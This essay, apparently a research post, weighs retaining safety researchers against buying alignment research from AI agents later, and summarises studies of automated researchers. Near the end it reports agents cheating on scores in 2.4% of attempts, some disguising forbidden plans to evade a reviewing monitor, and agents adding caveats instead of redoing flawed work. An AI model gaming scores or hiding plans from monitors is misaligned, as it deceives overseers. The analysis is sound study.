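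A break can be worthwhile even if it only slightly reduces a researcher's chance of quitting. An established researcher who takes a month off gives up 0.08 researcher-years of work. Assuming the usual departure rate of 15% a year, keeping her in the field now adds 5.2 researcher-years if the deadline is ten years away, and 2.4 if it is three years away. The month off therefore saves more research time than it uses if it lowers her chance of quitting by more than 1.6 percentage points with a ten-year deadline, or 3.4 points with a three-year deadline.

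### Keeping a researcher or finding another

A recruit who would not otherwise have joined the field adds about 2.5 researcher-years over ten years, and 0.9 over three, because she starts later and produces less than an established researcher. Keeping an established researcher is therefore worth two to three times as much as gaining a newcomer, before counting the junior researchers the established one can supervise.

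Suppose a senior colleague has fifty hours to spend. In the base case, spending them on recruiting yields about 0.04 researcher-years by year ten. Spending them on solving a researcher's visa problem, or finding her a better manager, does as much good if it raises the chance that she stays in the field by 0.7 percentage points. With a deadline in three years, recruiting does less good than direct research, so helping her has to match fifty hours of research instead, which requires raising her chance of staying by 1.1 points.

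These thresholds are low, but efforts to keep a researcher can still miss them. If she would have moved to another safety organization, keeping her in her present job may add nothing to the field. The help may also only postpone her departure. If it keeps her for one extra year, it has to raise her chance of staying by almost four percentage points to match recruiting over ten years. And a manager who spends fifty hours on every researcher will spend most of that time on people who were going to stay anyway. The time is best spent on people who are known to be thinking of leaving research altogether and have a problem that somebody can fix.

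Retaining researchers can also prevent them from doing more valuable work elsewhere. Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with nine other former OpenAI employees, according to Quartz. Anthropic now employs many safety researchers, including some who left OpenAI later. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) reports that Achiam said on leaving OpenAI that he could pursue AI safety from outside a frontier laboratory. If OpenAI had persuaded all these people to stay, their skills and their disagreements with management would have remained in one company.

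A new organization can quickly make up for the research time lost to a departure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experienced researcher loses a year setting one up, then hires four juniors who would otherwise not have found work in the field. If each is half as productive as she is, together they make up the lost year in six months. This matters because many juniors in the field are waiting for a supervisor. But if she could have taken on the same four juniors at her old employer, the only gain from the new organization is its independence.

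New organizations also vary in how much they share. Singh, citing The Economist, counts 29 research laboratories founded over two years with a combined $23 billion. Only slightly more than half of the laboratories had published any code. When a researcher joins one that publishes little, most of the field can no longer benefit from her skill, even if she works on safety every day. The best-known successes also make leaving to start an organization look more promising than it is, because researchers who leave and then fail to raise money are rarely written about.

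## Buying research from AI systems later instead of training people now

Researchers take years to train, need supervisors who are already busy, and often leave. A funder might avoid these problems by keeping her money invested until AI systems can do safety research, then paying for their work. If so, research labor could be saved in the form of money.

The researcher in the earlier example took a software job so that she could hire someone later, but she lost part of her year because suitable people were scarce and costly to find. Forethought argues that AI workers would remove this loss. Once an AI system can do a particular job, a funder can employ as many equally skilled copies as she can pay for, without spending anything to find them. She also chooses the research question when she hires, so her money buys hours not yet committed to any question, which nobody can store directly.

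Current prices make buying AI research later look attractive. Wen, Qiu and colleagues paid about $22 for each hour of an AI agent's research in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, including the computing for its experiments. A person who costs $200,000 a year and works 1,920 hours costs $104 an hour. In the first worked example, a funder could spend $10 million on 50 researcher-years now or have $12.8 million in five years, which would buy about 303 agent-years at $22 an hour. Saving is therefore better if an agent's hour is worth more than a sixth of a person's, which depends heavily on the task.

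### Problems that come with a score

Wen and colleagues worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This problem stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A method is scored by how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a fully trained strong one it closes. Two researchers spent seven days on four known methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

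The agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on coding problems. But when the researchers tried one of the top methods in Anthropic's training system, it made no significant difference. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the problem was unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success.

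In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried a similar approach on ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*).

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Agrees with a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request hidden in a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions planted in material it is processing |
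| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an unneeded advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows is false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
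| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one chip, and the whole search lasted up to 48 hours. Three to five benchmarks measured the failure. On each benchmark, a method's score was

(trained model − original model) / (perfect score − original model)

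The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closes 60%, 60% and 10% of the three gaps gets 33%, compared with an ordinary average of 43%, and a method that leaves any benchmark unimproved gets zero. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also hid one benchmark from the agents, and the top method beat the original model on it for all ten failures. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

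For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method. They submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. If all five agents worked throughout, their 32 agent-hours cost about $130 at the $4 an hour the study paid to run the model. One researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. Neither figure includes the cost of the chips used for training.

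Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the people could not see their results and try again. The agents' best method also came from about 150 attempts, while people offered about four ideas per failure. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error moved each score by about 3 points (an invented figure), the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have had better ideas. The experiment still shows that agents can cheaply search for a method once somebody has built the tests.

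Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 fix all ten failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. This result is more relevant to real systems than the results from small models. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the early version's score on that same audit.

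The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, which fits the evidence better.

### Problems without one

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents running that model the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one question per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

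The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' early ideas, but the agents dropped these after weak tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the researchers later criticized. The agents needed to start again in response, but they added caveats instead.

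Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would not have bought better research. That is bad news for a funder who is saving money to buy AI research later. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the whole budget in just over two days and failed in much the same way.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they acknowledge. The researchers also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research. But the rejections were not close, and the reviews are public.

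*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 30 October 2026) supports the same conclusion. It reports on agents that build benchmarks, the job that people did for Chen's study. An agent working alone built a test that was almost useless for finding weaknesses, because Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on it. When a person described the goal in one sentence, Opus 5 scored 83 on one benchmark and 91 on another. When a person wrote detailed instructions and chose the source material, it scored 66 and 84. There was only one run without human help, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the sources.

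The Russian press report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) describes a much larger trial, in which almost 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in twelve weeks. Two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with recent human papers and rated the agents' work higher for experimental rigor (9.02 against 7.00 out of 10) but slightly lower for novelty (7.05 against 7.45). AI judges may favor work that resembles their own. People set the general directions and then had to pick out the important results. If that took two hours per study (an invented figure), it would take almost a full researcher-year.

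### Adding and multiplying

A forum essay, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, describes two ways research by AI could combine with research by people. In the additive model, a problem needs a certain amount of work, and AI does whatever people don't. In the multiplicative model, people direct AI systems and judge their results, so better human understanding makes all the AI work more useful.

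Suppose that 600 researchers work alongside AI systems that can do 5,400 researcher-years of work a year, at $20,000 per researcher-year. (All the numbers here are invented, though 600 matches the 2025 headcount.) With H for human labor and A for AI labor, the two models are

additive: H + A

multiplicative: H · A / 540

The 540 makes the starting output the same in both.

| | Additive | Multiplicative |
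|---|---|---|
| Total yearly output, in researcher-years | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Gain from one more researcher | 1 | 10 |
| The same gain if AI labor doubles | 1 | 20 |
| Gain from $200,000 more AI labor | 10 | 11 |
| Output with no researchers | 5,400 | 0 |

In the additive model, a funder with $200,000 gets ten times as much from AI labor as from hiring a person. In the multiplicative model, the two purchases are about equally good, and spending the same amount on each works best.

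Switching from the additive to the multiplicative model can reverse the case for recruiting before an early deadline. In this example, the deadline is in three years and AI labor is available only in the last of them. If the recruit from the earlier base case would not otherwise have joined, her expected output is 0.46 researcher-years in the second year and 0.40 in the third. A funder could replace her third-year work for $8,000 in the additive model, but that work is worth 4.0 researcher-years in the multiplicative model. With a counterfactual share of 0.3, half a year of recruiting yields 1.3 researcher-years by the deadline in the multiplicative model, compared with 0.26 without AI.

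This assumes that a newcomer with a year or two of experience can direct AI systems half as well as an established researcher, but recruiting is worthwhile as long as the newcomer is at least 15% as good. The multiplicative model also exaggerates the value of an extra researcher, because it implies that doubling both the people and the AI labor would quadruple the output. If doubling both only doubled the output, an extra researcher would add 5 researcher-years, and recruiting would still be the better option.

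Neither model fits all research. In Chen's study, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own, which is close to what the additive model predicts. Li and colleagues found that detailed human direction helped a lot in building a test, which is closer to the multiplicative model. People seem to contribute a great deal to choosing a measure of success, but little to the search for a solution once a good measure exists.

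One reader of the forum essay doubted that supervisors' knowledge would be the bottleneck for long. He expected the main obstacle to be that nobody could safely use the most powerful models, so he preferred work on overseeing AI, which would help with every research problem. Another participant objected that nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe well enough to tell whether oversight has made a model safe to use. Both could be right, since a field that can't measure safety needs people with good judgment as well as better ways to measure it.

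### What becomes cheaper and what becomes scarcer

Routine coding skill loses value in both models. Kirgis's agents could already do the engineering for a research paper, so a course that mainly teaches people to run standard experiments may be out of date before its students graduate. Software that only saves programming time also loses value, and this is already happening as software becomes cheaper to rebuild.

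Good tests become scarcer in both models, because AI labor does little good until somebody decides what it should aim for. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects AI to automate experiments before conceptual work, which includes deciding what to measure. He sees little need to speed up the automation of experiments, since companies will develop nearly the same abilities to improve their own products. He would give higher priority to work that complements this automation, such as specifying better measures.

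Chen and colleagues found that when agents optimized for a single benchmark, the methods they produced did not work more generally. Each failure therefore needs several tests from different sources, plus one that the agents never see. If a few researchers build these tests now, they could make thousands of hours of later AI work more useful.

The value of being able to judge results and set problems depends more on which model is right. In the additive model, people's judgment is valuable only until AI systems can supply it cheaply, while in the multiplicative model it becomes more valuable as AI labor grows. Another reader of the essay found language models useful only for questions whose answers he almost knew, because he could then recognize a wrong answer. If others have the same experience, researchers still need to do some experiments themselves, even when an agent could do them faster,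 because juniors develop judgment through that work.

Mentoring should also happen before AI labor arrives. In the earlier calculation, a mentor gives up about 0.1 researcher-years of direct work per fellow. In the multiplicative model, a mentor who could be directing AI systems gives up ten times as much, or about one researcher-year per fellow. Few mentors would have time for juniors in the months when juniors' judgment would be most valuable.

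Access to the strongest AI systems is scarce in both models, and it may not be for sale. When Anthropic limited its best model's ability to do AI research, outsiders could not pay more to get around the limit. A researcher inside the company, or one it trusts, might be able to use AI labor that a rich foundation can't.

### Price, supply and time

The price of an agent-hour could rise sharply once AI can do valuable research, because companies will want the same chips to make their models more capable. In *AI #192*, Zvi noted that Anthropic had arranged a $63 billion debt deal for one type of chip. A safety funder with $1 billion would have less than 2% of that. The funder could partly hedge by owning shares in AI companies, which would probably rise with demand for AI labor. However, Forethought warns that today's leaders are more likely to lose their position if AI takes longer to develop.

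Suppose a funder saves $200,000 for three years at 5% instead of paying for one researcher-year now. If AI agents then charge $22 an hour, she can buy 5.5 agent-years. If an agent's hour is half as useful as a person's, that equals about 2.7 researcher-years, so saving is better if she has more than about a 37% chance of being able to buy the labor before the deadline. At $60 an hour, she breaks even only if she is certain to be able to buy it. For open-ended research of the kind Kirgis and colleagues tested, an agent's hour may be worth almost nothing, which would make saving the worse choice at any price.

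AI labor may also be available only briefly. An AI system that can do safety research can probably help build its successor, so the deadline could follow within months. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who co-invented training on human feedback, expects much faster gains in AI capabilities within a year or two. In *AI #193*, Zvi quoted Anthropic's warning to investors that the company "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

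More money can buy more agents, but it can't always make an experiment finish sooner. If each test takes 30 minutes, as in Chen's study, an agent can run 4,320 tests in a row in 90 days. If a failure appears only after a system has worked for three days, the agent can run only 30 tests in that time. Chen and colleagues worry that safety research will therefore speed up less than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

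Forethought expects that if AI comes late, progress will be slower, leaving a longer period in which to buy research from AI systems. Saving money to buy research later therefore works best when there would also have been time to train people, and it is a poor substitute for training when time is short.

### Whether anyone can trust the results

Chen and colleagues' monitoring caught agents cheating to raise their scores in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases the agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. A few agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. But the reviewer that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that another kind of reviewer would have noticed.

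Research can also mislead people when no agent is trying to deceive them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, whose results experts can check, from "fuzzy" ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Judging from all the evidence whether a new model is safe is a fuzzy task, and people may be systematically bad at it. If developers train agents to win human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. In most sciences, experiments eventually expose such mistakes, but in alignment a company might release a dangerous model before that happens.

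Buying more AI labor helps little if all the agents share the same weaknesses. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the agents have a common blind spot, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 10%, and another thousand studies by the same model would not bring it below 10%. A funder could buy work from several developers' models, which may have fewer errors in common, but somebody would still have to decide which results to trust when they conflicted.
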